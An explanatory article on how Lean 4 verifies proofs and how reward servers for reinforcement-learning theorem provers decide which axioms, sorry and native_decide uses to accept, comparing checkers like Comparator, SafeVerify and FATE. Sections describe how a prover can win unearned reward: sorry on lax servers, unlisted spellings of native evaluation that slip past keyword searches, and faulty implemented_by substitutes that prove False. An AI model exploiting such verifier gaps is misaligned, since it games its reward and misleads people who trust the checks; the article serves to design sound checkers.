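# Disallowed tactics and axioms in reinforcement learning for formal theorem proving

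## How Lean checks a proof and how the result becomes a reward

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A mathematician or a program writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's notation, and Lean checks whether the proof is correct. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and Lean 4, the current generation, came out in September 2023. Because the check needs no human judge, AI developers use it to train provers, which are language models (or systems built on them) that write Lean proofs. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward is based on whether Lean accepts the proof.

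Developers and benchmark maintainers usually require more than acceptance by Lean. A proof may not contain unfinished steps or add axioms, and in most cases it may not rely on the result of running compiled code. Some of these rules exclude only proofs that prove nothing, while others also exclude proofs that are almost certainly right. Telling the two kinds of rule apart takes some knowledge of what Lean checks.

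### From a statement to a proof term

The *Tactics* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the standard online textbook, works through a small theorem. Given a proof hp of proposition p and a proof hq of proposition q, "p and q and p" holds.

```lean
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The word `by` begins a list of tactics, commands that each produce part of the proof. Lean starts with a single goal, p ∧ q ∧ p, which it parses as p ∧ (q ∧ p). The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that proofs of A and B together give a proof of A ∧ B, so it replaces the goal with two smaller ones, p and q ∧ p. The tactic `exact hp` proves p with the hypothesis hp. The second `apply And.intro` splits q ∧ p into q and p, and the last two lines prove those.

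These commands build an object called the proof term, which Lean can print:

```lean
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

The proof term is a function that takes two propositions, p and q, and their proofs, hp and hq, and returns the pair ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩. In Lean's logic a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a term has the right type. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks every finished proof this way against the rules of the logic. Here hq has type q and hp has type p, so the inner pair has type q ∧ p. The outer pair then has type p ∧ (q ∧ p), which is the statement to be proved, so the kernel accepts the proof.

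The kernel does not search for proofs or fill gaps in them. As the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the Lean Language Reference explains, an earlier stage called elaboration runs the tactics and translates everything into a much simpler core language, which allows the kernel to be small. The official kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself, so people can compare their results. A buggy tactic can produce a bad term, but the kernel will then reject it, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, as Lean's developers note at the start of their manual.

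The textbook also gives a shorter script for the same theorem, with two tactics instead of five, and Lean builds exactly the same term from it. The kernel therefore receives no record of which tactics the prover typed. Enforcing a ban on a tactic requires checking the source text, unless the tactic leaves some mark in the term.

Real provers lean on much stronger tactics than these. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, print a proof that an early prover, GPT-f, found for the claim that a² + b² = 2 implies ab ≤ 1. It is one line long:

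```lean
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` tries to prove the goal by combining known inequalities, and the bracketed items are hints. The useful hint is (a − b)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. Without hints, the tactic fails on this goal. The model had to come up with the squares. The tactic then did the algebra, and the kernel checked the resulting proof term.

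### Mathlib, axioms and `sorry`

Names such as `sq_nonneg` come from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Volunteers started it in 2017, and every contribution must go through code review, according to *Growing Mathlib* (2025). In July 2026 it had 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). Provers build on Mathlib. For instance, *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives its model a file that opens with `import Mathlib` and ends with the statement to prove. A theorem that cites Mathlib inherits the assumptions of Mathlib's proofs, which is one reason to track assumptions automatically.

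An assumption of this kind is an axiom: a constant that the author declares to have a certain type, with no construction behind it. Lean lets anyone declare one. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean Language Reference shows how badly that can go:

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The kernel correctly accepts the theorem, because 2 = 5 follows from a false assumption. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true or even consistent with the others.

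Three axioms come with Lean, and mathematicians accept them everywhere in Lean mathematics. These are the standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other: (a ↔ b) → a = b.
- `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient. If one groups the natural numbers by their remainder modulo 7, then 4 and 11 become the same element.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one: Nonempty α → α.

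These axioms yield principles that ordinary classical proofs use without comment. Lean's library uses the quotient construction to prove that two functions are equal if they have the same outputs on all inputs. Combining this result with choice and `propext` gives the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is true or false. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* describes the argument, called Diaconescu's theorem, in its chapter *Axioms and Computation*.

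`sorry`, which people write as a placeholder for a missing proof so that they can continue with the rest of a file, also works through an axiom. The axiom, `sorryAx`, supplies an element of any type and hence a proof of any proposition. If `sorry` replaces the five tactics of `test`, the kernel accepts the resulting term because it has the right type. Lean prints a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`, but not an error. Lean also turns a proof that stops with an error into an axiom, but in that case the error message shows that the proof failed.

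The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom on which the theorem depends. For `test` there are none. For a typical result with some classical reasoning in it, such as the manual's example `nextOdd`, the output is

```
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

The printed list includes axioms that a theorem uses only through its lemmas. If theorem B uses lemma A, and lemma A contains `sorry`, then `sorryAx` is listed for B too. The check marks beside proved theorems in Lean's editor give less assurance. The *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter of the Lean Language Reference warns that they appear even when a lemma the theorem depends on is unfinished. Most of the rules depend on the axiom check, which compares the printed list with a list of permitted axioms.

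### The training loop

Training repeats a cycle in which the prover receives a formal statement and samples a group of complete proofs for it. A server compiles each proof with Lean and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. An optimiser then adjusts the model to make successful proofs more likely. Ji and colleagues sampled 24 attempts per statement and added a bonus for correct formatting, about a fifth the size of the reward for compiling. They also tried finer rewards based on Lean's detailed error messages but did not get good results.

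How hard a given proof pushes on the model depends on how the rest of its group did. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, write g(Y) = 1 if proof Y passes the Lean verifier and g(Y) = 0 otherwise. In a group of G proofs, every token of proof Yᵢ then receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{g(Y_i) - \operatorname{mean}(g(Y_1),\dots,g(Y_G))}{\operatorname{std}(g(Y_1),\dots,g(Y_G))}.$$

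Kim and Yun also add credit for individual tactics, but they keep this whole-proof term in their objective. Training makes a proof more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 6 of 24 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets about +4.8. If all succeed or all fail, the numerator is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the group. For this reason, Ji and colleagues drop such groups and pick training statements that their model already proves between an eighth and a half of the time.

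The formula gives its largest weight to the only successful attempt at a hard statement. This is desirable when the success is real, but if the server accepts a proof it should have rejected, that proof gets the same large weight.

People also use Lean's verdicts to score and compare provers, often on two benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench. MiniF2F, by Zheng and colleagues, has 488 problems from competitions and from school and university courses, with 244 of them in the test set. PutnamBench, by Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), takes its problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. It started with 640 problems in Lean and now has 672.

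miniF2F and PutnamBench have both gone from very hard to nearly solved. In 2021, GPT-f proved 24.6% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt each, and by late 2025 *Ax-Prover* (2025) described the benchmark as saturated. When PutnamBench launched, the best systems in Lean solved a single problem. In August 2026, the company Logical Intelligence reported on its page *Aleph prover* (2026) that its system had proved all 672. The proofs average 924 lines, or roughly 620,000 lines in total, and the longest is 7,598 lines. Hardly anybody will read them, so trust in them depends on the automatic check and the rules that go with it.

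Rules about axioms don't help when the formal statement misstates the problem, because Lean still accepts a valid proof of that statement. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that the formal and English versions disagree for more than half of miniF2F's problems, and Logical Intelligence had to correct 28 statements in PutnamBench while working toward its full score.

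### The reward as a formula

Let s be a statement, Y a proposed proof, and Ax(Y) the set of axioms that `#print axioms` would list for the finished theorem. Let A be the set of axioms that the rules permit. The reward is then

$$R(s,Y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Lean accepts } Y \text{ as a proof of } s \text{ and } \mathrm{Ax}(Y) \subseteq A,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formulas in the training papers are usually shorter. Kim and Yun's g(Y) and the objective of Ji and colleagues each require only that the proof passes the verifier. Whether the second condition is enforced then depends on what the server rejects. The condition is still necessary, because dropping it would put every axiom into A, including `sorryAx`. On a server that checks only for errors, the one-word proof `sorry` would then receive full reward on every statement.

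The remaining questions are how to choose A and how a checker determines whether A contains Ax(Y). The checker can get the list of axioms from Lean or search the source text for forbidden words. These methods can give different results, because a text search for `sorry` will reject a sound proof that has the word in a comment and miss a `sorry` in an imported file.

The choice of A can exclude three different things. One is an incomplete proof, which depends on `sorryAx`. Excluding it does not reject any valid proofs, because the prover has not yet proved the statement.

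Another is a proof that rests on an extra axiom that the prover declared. Such a proof can be complete and correct, but it establishes "if this axiom holds, then s" rather than s itself. The axiom might be a well-known result that Mathlib lacks, or it might be `False`. `#print axioms` prints its name in either case, and the reader has to judge whether the axiom is acceptable.

The last is a proof that is probably valid but requires more trust. A later edition of the Lean manual's *Axioms* chapter uses the tactic `native_decide` to prove that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The claim is true, since 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500. But the tactic uses native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and records the answer as an axiom with `_native` in its name. The trusted base, meaning all the software and assumptions that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid,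 then includes Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

This proof earns 0 under the strict rule, where A contains only the three standard axioms, and 1 under the permissive rule, where A also includes the axioms of native evaluation. In current versions of Lean, each native evaluation creates its own axiom, so a permissive A has to admit a whole family of axiom names rather than a fixed list.

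## Logical analysis: what each exclusion protects

`sorry`, a declared axiom and native evaluation all reach the kernel as axioms. They differ in what the axiom may assert:

- `sorryAx` supplies an element of every type α.
- A declared axiom supplies an element of one type T, which the author picks.
- Native evaluation supplies a proof of e = true, where e is a Boolean expression without variables, and only after Lean has compiled e, run it and got `true`.

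`sorryAx` and a declared axiom can both prove `False`, from which everything else follows. A declared axiom can do this by mistake. Lean's manual gives the example of a principle that many programmers believe: if a function on lists works for every element type, then changing the elements before or after applying it gives the same result. But with excluded middle, one can define a function that returns the empty list when the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns its input. Suppose a list has one element of some other type, and the change turns that element into 42. Changing the element before applying the function gives the empty list, while changing it afterwards gives [42]. Adding the principle as an axiom therefore makes it possible to prove that these two lists are equal, which is false.

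Since Lean cannot catch such mistakes, an automatic reward has to reject every axiom that isn't on an approved list. This rule also excludes some honest work. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) takes two results from the literature as axioms. A human referee may well accept a theorem on those terms, but no referee reviews the proofs sent to a reward server.

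Native evaluation is much more restricted. Its axiom is true if the program computes the value that the definition of e specifies. The case for excluding it is that the program might compute a different value.

### One statement by four routes

Take the claim that there are 25 primes below 100. In Lean one can write it with a deliberately naive test for primality:

```lean
def isPrime (n : Nat) : Bool :=
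  2 ≤ n && (List.range n).all fun d => d < 2 || n % d != 0

def primeCount : Nat := ((List.range 100).filter isPrime).length

theorem count25 : primeCount = 25 := by decide
```

`List.range n` is the list 0, 1, …, n − 1. The test accepts n if n is at least 2 and no d from 2 to n − 1 divides it, and `primeCount` counts the accepted numbers below 100. Since the test stops at the first divisor, the count takes 1,132 remainder calculations, 1,010 of them to confirm the 25 primes.

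The tactic `decide` works on any statement that comes with a decision procedure, a program that returns either a proof of the statement or a refutation. The tactic relies on the kernel treating two expressions as the same if they compute to the same value. *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines* (Melquiond, 2026) gives an example from Rocq, a proof assistant with a similar logic, where a proof of 2 = 2 is also a proof of 1 + 1 = 2.

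With plain `decide`, Lean's elaborator (the stage that runs tactics) evaluates the procedure by unfolding definitions. If the answer is positive, Lean builds a short proof term showing that the procedure returns true by computation. The kernel then repeats the evaluation to check the term. `#print axioms` lists nothing outside the three standard axioms. On a computation of this size, the elaborator may reach its default limits and fail.

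`decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's evaluation of the decision procedure and has the kernel evaluate it once. The kernel ignores the settings that keep the elaborator from unfolding certain definitions. The tactic adds no axioms.

Either way, evaluation has to produce an answer, and sometimes it gets stuck. The Lean Language Reference warns that evaluating a procedure defined by well-founded recursion can require evaluating the separate proof that the recursion ends. Axioms can also block evaluation. Excluded middle supplies a "decision procedure" for every proposition, but its evaluation stops at `Classical.choice`, which has no computation rule.

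With `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, the kernel does none of the 1,132 remainder calculations. According to Lean's source documentation, Lean compiles the expression, runs it, checks that the result is `true`, and adds an axiom asserting this. Using that axiom, the kernel checks only the short step from "the procedure returns true" to "there are 25 primes". The axiom list now includes a name like `count25._native.native_decide.ax_1`.

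Anyone who accepts this proof has to trust more software. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists what must hold for compiled programs: any substitute code must match the logical definitions, Lean's compiler must preserve the program's meaning when translating it to C, and the C compiler must also preserve that meaning. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), which depends on a very large native computation, adds Lean's runtime and the arithmetic library. Its project also re-ran about one percent of the batches in Lean's interpreter, so the results for those batches don't rely on the C compiler, though they still rely on Lean's own compiler.

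`bv_decide` can't take the statement as it stands, because it handles only Booleans and bit vectors, which are numbers with a fixed count of binary digits. It can prove the separate facts behind the count, such as that 97 is prime:

```lean
theorem prime97 (a b : BitVec 14) (ha : a < 97) (hb : b < 97) :
    a * b ≠ 97 := by
  bv_decide
```

Fourteen bits are enough because the largest product, 96 × 96 = 9,216, is below 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so no product wraps around. Similar theorems for the other 24 primes, plus a divisor for each of the 73 composite numbers, would give the count.

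According to Lean's documentation, the tactic assumes the opposite, a × b = 97, and turns the assumptions into a circuit of logic gates with an algorithm that Lean's developers have verified in Lean. It converts the circuit into a list of logical clauses and passes them to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, which searches for values that satisfy them all. If CaDiCaL finds some, the tactic shows them as a counterexample. If there are none, CaDiCaL writes a certificate of impossibility, which a checker verifies line by line. The checker has a soundness proof in Lean, so nobody needs to trust the solver. But the checker runs as compiled code, and its result enters the proof as an axiom. `prime97` therefore fails the strict rule, even though almost every part of its proof has been formally verified.

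### When the compiled code is not the definition

Suppose the definition of e evaluates to false but the compiled program returns true. The kernel can then prove e = false, while the new axiom states e = true. These contradict each other, so the native axiom becomes as powerful as `sorry`.

A compiler bug could cause such a disagreement, but an author doesn't have to find one. Lean has attributes, annotations on a definition, that tell the compiler to run something else:

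- `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function.
- `extern` substitutes code from outside Lean, typically written in C.
- `csimp` substitutes another Lean function and demands a proof that the two are equal.

Substitutes declared with `implemented_by` or `csimp` exist for speed. Lean's documentation shows an equality test for arrays whose substitute first checks whether both arrays sit at the same memory address, in which case it need not compare their contents. This gives the same answer, often faster. However, Lean does not check that an `implemented_by` substitute agrees with the original, and the documentation states that a wrong one makes it possible to prove `False` with `native_decide`. `csimp` is safer because it requires a proof that the two agree, but that proof may itself rest on `sorry` or another axiom, so an auditor has to check its axioms too.

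Mario Carneiro, who wrote an independent checker for Lean called lean4lean, has made this point for years. In *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025), he argued that accepting native evaluation means "trusting an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", since every library and every submitted file can add substitutes. On this view, checking the axiom list for the entry is useful only for confirming that a proof does not use native evaluation.

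Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, replied that the objection doesn't apply to `bv_decide` because the code it runs can only use substitutes from Lean's core library, a finite set that people can review. Carneiro answered that a reader of the finished proof could not tell whether `bv_decide` or something else had produced the native step, and posted a file in which a false theorem passed every later inspection. To rule that out, one would have to trust the whole process that built the proof, and the kernel is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

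The Lean Language Reference takes a position close to Böving's. It calls native evaluation inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide` generally trustworthy, because the additional trusted code is fixed and vetted, and reserves its warning for direct use of native evaluation. But it defines a proof attempt as honest if the aim is a valid proof, whatever mistakes the attempt contains, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. By the manual's own standard, its reassurance does not extend to what a prover submits during training. Reinforcement learning can find a bad substitute without any intent to deceive, because the substitute only has to succeed once to earn the reward.

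An intermediate rule would allow native evaluation but forbid the submitted file to change what the compiler runs. Carneiro has suggested a similar rule, which would ban or whitelist `implemented_by` and `extern` and track the axioms behind `csimp`. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* applies a version of this by hand. The project evaluates 25 Boolean checkers outside the kernel and includes an audit that verifies that none of the project's own constants used by the checkers carries `implemented_by` or `extern`. Lean's compiler and the substitutes in its libraries stay in the trusted base, but the submitted file can no longer add to them.

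### From one general axiom to one per computation

Until Lean 4.28, a single pair of axioms covered all native evaluation. Lean had a special function, `reduceBool`, which in logic simply returned its input. When the kernel met it in a proof, the kernel called the compiled code and used the answer. The axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` carried that answer over to the original expression:

```lean
Lean.ofReduceBool (a b : Bool) : Lean.reduceBool a = b → a = b
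```

The other axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, asserts only `True` and serves as a tag. Hanson (2026) explains in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?* that in the original design one could still prove things by native evaluation without Lean detecting it. The developers later made `reduceBool` refer to `trustCompiler` so that any use of `reduceBool` would appear in the axiom list. External checkers could not verify proofs by native evaluation because they had no access to Lean's compiler.

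Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced the replacement in February 2026, and it shipped in March with The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) among the highlights of the release notes. The tactic now runs the program itself and writes the result down as a new axiom, and the kernel no longer calls the compiler. Breitner's example shows the effect on a theorem proved by `bv_decide`. Before the change, `#print axioms` gave

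```
[propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
```

and afterwards

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The new name shows which theorem and which tactic the axiom came from, and a reader can look up exactly what it asserts. A checker without a compiler can treat the axiom like any other and verify the rest of the proof. Lean 4.35 removed the old machinery.

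This answers part of Carneiro's complaint. In a large project whose authors are honest, a reader can now tell the native steps of `bv_decide` from other native steps. The name is weak evidence if an author is dishonest. When Carneiro proposed a special axiom for `bv_decide` in 2025, Böving pointed out that anybody else could use it too, and Carneiro agreed. A reader also can't tell from the statement `e = true` which substitutes the compiler used to reach its answer.

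Axiom lists have also become longer. The list for the main theorem of *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) has the three standard axioms and 1,215 generated ones. Each can be inspected, but in practice a program will have to do it. Other papers from the same month, including the one on the Morgan-Mullen conjecture, still report the old axioms, so a checker that accepts several versions of Lean has to recognise both schemes.

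### Does the strict rule remove theorems or only proofs?

Defenders of the strict rule can argue that it costs nothing in mathematics, since anything true by native evaluation also has an ordinary proof. The argument is easy to make precise. Let Y be a proof of s that uses native axioms n₁, …, nₖ, where nᵢ states eᵢ = true. Suppose that each nᵢ has a proof πᵢ from the standard axioms alone. Putting πᵢ in the place of nᵢ throughout gives a new proof Y′ of the same statement s, and Y′ satisfies the strict rule. Its length is roughly

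$$|Y'| \approx |Y| + \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\pi_i|.$$

So everything turns on whether the πᵢ exist and how long they are.

They exist if the compiled answer is correct and eᵢ consists of total functions, which are proven in Lean to finish on every input. Evaluating eᵢ from the definitions then takes finitely many steps and ends in `true`, and each step is an equation that the kernel can check. Where automatic evaluation gets stuck, as it can with well-founded recursion, the proof can apply the defining equations one at a time.

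The strict rule does remove some theorems about functions marked `partial`. Lean lets programmers use this mark to skip the proof that a function terminates. The compiler produces working code for the function, but the logic contains only its type and no equations for it. Native evaluation can therefore establish facts about such functions that have no kernel proof. In 2022, a participant in the Lean forum defended native evaluation for quick proofs about small pieces of software that use `partial` or `extern` functions. Competition problems and textbook theorems don't involve such functions, so the loss matters little for the usual benchmarks.

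Length is the more serious difficulty. In *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), Böving explains that native execution can run the same procedure several orders of magnitude faster than the step-by-step reduction behind `decide`. Some SAT certificates take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes, and a record of the steps that checked one would be no easier for the kernel to process than the certificate itself. The server also enforces a time limit during training, and if Y′ exceeds it, Y′ gets a reward of 0, as if it didn't exist.

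But the replacement proof doesn't have to repeat the computation. A few lines of induction prove the formula behind the manual's sum from 0 to 1,000, and the same lines would work for a sum to a million. GasStationManager, a pseudonymous forum user, built an AI agent that takes a proof containing `native_decide` and looks for another way to prove the same step. GasStationManager tried it on solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by the prover Aristotle and on a few miniF2F solutions by Kimina Prover, and all the attempts eventually succeeded. The test was small and run by the tool's own developer, but the explanation offered for the success, that AI provers mostly use `native_decide` for small base cases in these proofs, is plausible.

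Larger projects have had mixed success in avoiding `native_decide`. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, has 2,627 theorems, of which 145 use `native_decide` directly, including all its computations of equilibria. Its attempt to switch them to `decide` failed because the matrix calculations use `Fin.foldl`, a looping function that the kernel doesn't reduce efficiently. The paper calls this an engineering problem, not an impossibility, which seems right because the loops can be written differently. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) can check the same finite steps with or without native evaluation, so whether a result passes the strict rule can depend on how one builds the project. With a well-chosen method, the kernel can also handle large ranges of numbers. *A Kernel-Certified Verification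 of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) shows without native evaluation that no three consecutive numbers below 10^14 are all powerful (divisible by the square of each of their prime factors).

The claim therefore holds as a statement about logic, apart from functions like the `partial` ones, but not as a statement about what a given prover can prove within a given time. Under the strict rule, a prover has to find a proof short enough for the kernel to check. For some true statements it may not find one, or none may exist.

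### The kernel's own shortcuts

Even under `decide +kernel`, the 1,132 remainder calculations in the prime example rely on compiled code as well as logic. Lean defines the natural numbers from zero and "one more than", so 97 is a chain of 97 steps, and computing with such chains would be impractical. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* explains that the kernel instead stores numbers compactly and calculates with a fast compiled arithmetic library, usually GMP. Addition, multiplication, remainders and greatest common divisors all work this way. If one of these shortcuts disagreed with the logical definition, it could undermine soundness, just as a bad `implemented_by` can.

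In the discussion that *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025) started, Carneiro noted that the list of built-in operations has kept growing and that the additions had introduced two soundness bugs. The strict rule thus still trusts some compiled computation and differs from the permissive rule partly in degree.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, had defended the distinction three years earlier. Cheval (2022), in *Type theory of lean 4*, asked whether an older consistency proof still applied to Lean 4, and the conversation turned to `reduceBool`. De Moura wrote that GMP was heavily tested, did a clearly specified job and had several possible replacements, whereas Lean's compiler was new, had a far more complicated job and contained many bugs. He had added `reduceBool` for users who didn't mind a large trusted base, but he regretted adding it and wanted it kept out of Mathlib. Carneiro disagreed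 that it was a mistake and preferred graded trust, with native evaluation confined to a clearly marked part of the library. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard observed that mathematicians already accept proofs with less checking, such as that of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which handles the smaller numbers with custom code that perhaps only its authors ever looked at.

The strongest reason for a reward to accept the kernel's shortcuts but not the compiler's seems to be who can add to them, more than how much code must be trusted. Only Lean's developers can extend the kernel's fixed list, but whoever writes the file can extend the compiler's, and in training the model writes the file.

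Rocq treats compiled evaluation as part of checking a proof, so unlike Lean it does not record it as an axiom. When Rocq's kernel compares two expressions, it can compile them to bytecode or machine code and compare the results, which users request with the tactics `vm_compute` and `native_compute`. Rocq's *Module Nativeconv*, the part of the kernel library that does the machine-code comparison, compiles to the programming language OCaml. Rocq's manual does treat built-in operations such as floating-point multiplication as axioms, and the command `Print Assumptions` lists them. A Rocq version of the prime count could thus use compiled evaluation and still have an empty list of assumptions. The absence of extra axioms therefore guarantees less in Rocq than in Lean, and a rule based only on the axiom list would allow compiled evaluation in Rocq while rejecting it in Lean.

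### Proposals to verify the compiler

A proof that Lean's compiler is correct would remove much of the reason for the strict rule. Voss guessed in May 2025 that such a proof might take tens of millions of dollars of labour and would probably be harder than verifying CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. Carneiro also described a technical obstacle. Lean derives the kernel's version of a definition and the compiled version separately from a common source that it doesn't store, so the finished files lack information that a verifier would need.

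Böving said in December 2025 that the developers did not want to verify the compiler, because they would then have to repair proofs every time they changed it. He thought it more realistic to add separate evaluation engines that people can trust. De Moura had raised a similar idea in 2022, a much simpler compiler just for proofs by computation. Jason Rute, another participant in Voss's discussion, listed ways to make `native_decide` less necessary, such as a trustworthy tactic for the common cases or kernel speedups that are proved correct.

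The estimates of effort now look dated. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing AI agents in parallel. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years. The port meets all 4,908 recorded proof obligations and uses only the three standard axioms. It contains `csimp` substitutes, each proved equal to the definition it replaces.

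Porting an existing proof is easier than inventing one, and CompCert covers only the translation from C to assembly. The step from Lean to C remains unverified, and Wang and colleagues still count Lean's compiler and runtime among the things one has to trust. Their results are more relevant to Böving's worry about maintenance. They gave an AI agent 24 hours of working time to improve the ported compiler, and it produced 106 variants that passed the full compiler and proof builds. Test programs compiled with the best variant ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert, and the main correctness theorem remained intact. Updating proofs as a compiler changes may be less of a burden than it was in 2025. Even so, a verified compiler would guarantee agreement with the logical definitions only for code without unproved substitutes, so a checker would still have to control the use of `implemented_by`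 and `extern`.

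## The written rules: what checkers and benchmarks forbid

Whoever writes a checker, runs a benchmark or trains a prover chooses which axioms a Lean proof may use, because no central body sets the rule. They record the choice in a README file, a paper's appendix, a prompt or a forum thread. Most have adopted the strict rule for final results, but they enforce it in different ways, and some of these methods can accept proofs that use native evaluation.

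The most thorough method is *Comparator*, a tool from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. It takes a trusted file that states a theorem and an untrusted file that contains a proposed proof. The FRO developed it for AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions on Kaggle. *SafeVerify*, by GasStationManager, is an earlier tool with the same purpose.

Two recent benchmarks use only Comparator to judge solutions. The FRO's own benchmark, lean-eval, counts a problem as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the solution, and readable or reusable code earns no extra credit, according to Lean's leaderboard page. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to check whether a system has proved or disproved, in Lean, each of 68 conjectures from Paul Erdős's collection that were open in August 2026. Of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others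 0%.

Other benchmarks have looser rules. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) checks solutions to its algebra problems by searching for forbidden words and then compiling the file. On the project page for their benchmark, PutnamBench, Tsoukalas and colleagues ask for a paper describing the method behind each result but set no rule on axioms.

*Kimina Lean Server* (2025), by Project Numina and the Kimi Team, describes software that checks large batches of proofs in parallel for reinforcement learning. Dos Santos (2025) announced on the Lean forum that the team had used it to train Kimina-Prover. The server returns Lean's feedback on each proof, and whoever turns that feedback into a reward decides which axioms to allow.

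Some rules also apply to provers and human authors while they are writing proofs. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives a general-purpose language model access to Lean and keeps it working until a checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out. The program's prompt allows `native_decide` in drafts but not in the final proof. *Linter for native_decide* (Rothgang, 2025) proposes a linter, a program that warns authors about unwanted patterns in their source code, to alert Mathlib's human contributors when they use `native_decide`.

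| Checker or benchmark | What it excludes | How it detects this | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Axioms outside a list that the user sets, normally the three standard ones; altered statements | Inspects the exported proof and replays it in one or more kernels | After submission |
| SafeVerify | Axioms beyond the standard three; altered statements | Replays the compiled file in the kernel and inspects the result | After compilation |
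| lean-eval | Whatever Comparator rejects | Comparator, with two kernels | At scoring |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Axioms beyond the standard three; altered statements | Comparator, in a container of its own | At scoring |
| FATE | Words such as `axiom`, `opaque`, `unsafe` and `unsound`; altered statements; `sorry` | Searches the text, then compiles the file | At scoring |
| Mathlib's linter | `native_decide` | Recognises the tactic in the source | When an author compiles a file |
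| h1 | Axioms beyond the standard three in the final proof only | SafeVerify | At each submission |
| PutnamBench | No stated rule on axioms | SafeVerify, for some leaderboard entries | Before listing a result |
| Kimina Lean Server | Depends on the user | Returns Lean's feedback | During training |

### Banned words and checked dependencies

FATE removes comments before it searches a proof for forbidden keywords, so the word "axiom" in a comment doesn't make the proof fail. It then rejects any proof that contains a forbidden keyword, or whose definitions or theorem don't match the originals character for character. Only proofs that pass both steps go to Lean, which checks for errors and `sorry`.

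Jiang and colleagues do not name `native_decide` among their forbidden words, and it causes neither an error nor a `sorry`, so a proof that uses it passes unless their full list is longer. This will seldom matter in abstract algebra, but one FATE problem is to prove that the eight-element symmetry group of a square is isomorphic to its own automorphism group. A program could settle that by trying cases. Moalla and colleagues later ran FATE's hardest set with SafeVerify instead, so the same proof could count in one evaluation and fail in the other.

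Adding `native_decide` to the list would not close the gap, because Lean has other spellings for it. Kyle Miller, a participant in the linter discussion, pointed out two:

```lean
theorem count25 : primeCount = 25 := by decide +native
theorem count25' : primeCount = 25 := by
  decide (config := { native := true })
```

Neither contains the forbidden word. Miller suggested flagging any `decide` with "native" in its options, but this would also flag `decide -native`, which explicitly turns native evaluation off. The broader check would still miss `bv_decide`, which doesn't contain the word "native", and any lemma in an imported file.

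Text searches also reject sound proofs. Some ban the keyword `opaque`, which declares a constant whose definition Lean keeps hidden. The keyword adds no assumption, since Lean requires evidence that the constant's type has an element. A search for `axiom` that matches parts of words would also reject a helper lemma named `pairing_axiom`.

The axiom check avoids these errors because every way of writing native evaluation adds an axiom. Miller confirmed this in the linter discussion and first concluded that the axiom check alone would be enough. He then partly took this back, since a linter can give the author immediate feedback, including why Mathlib does not allow the tactic. Eric Wieser added that checking the axioms of the whole library once would take much less computation than tracing the same lemmas again for every new theorem. A text search is useful for giving an honest author early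 feedback, but it is a poor way to decide whether a proof counts.

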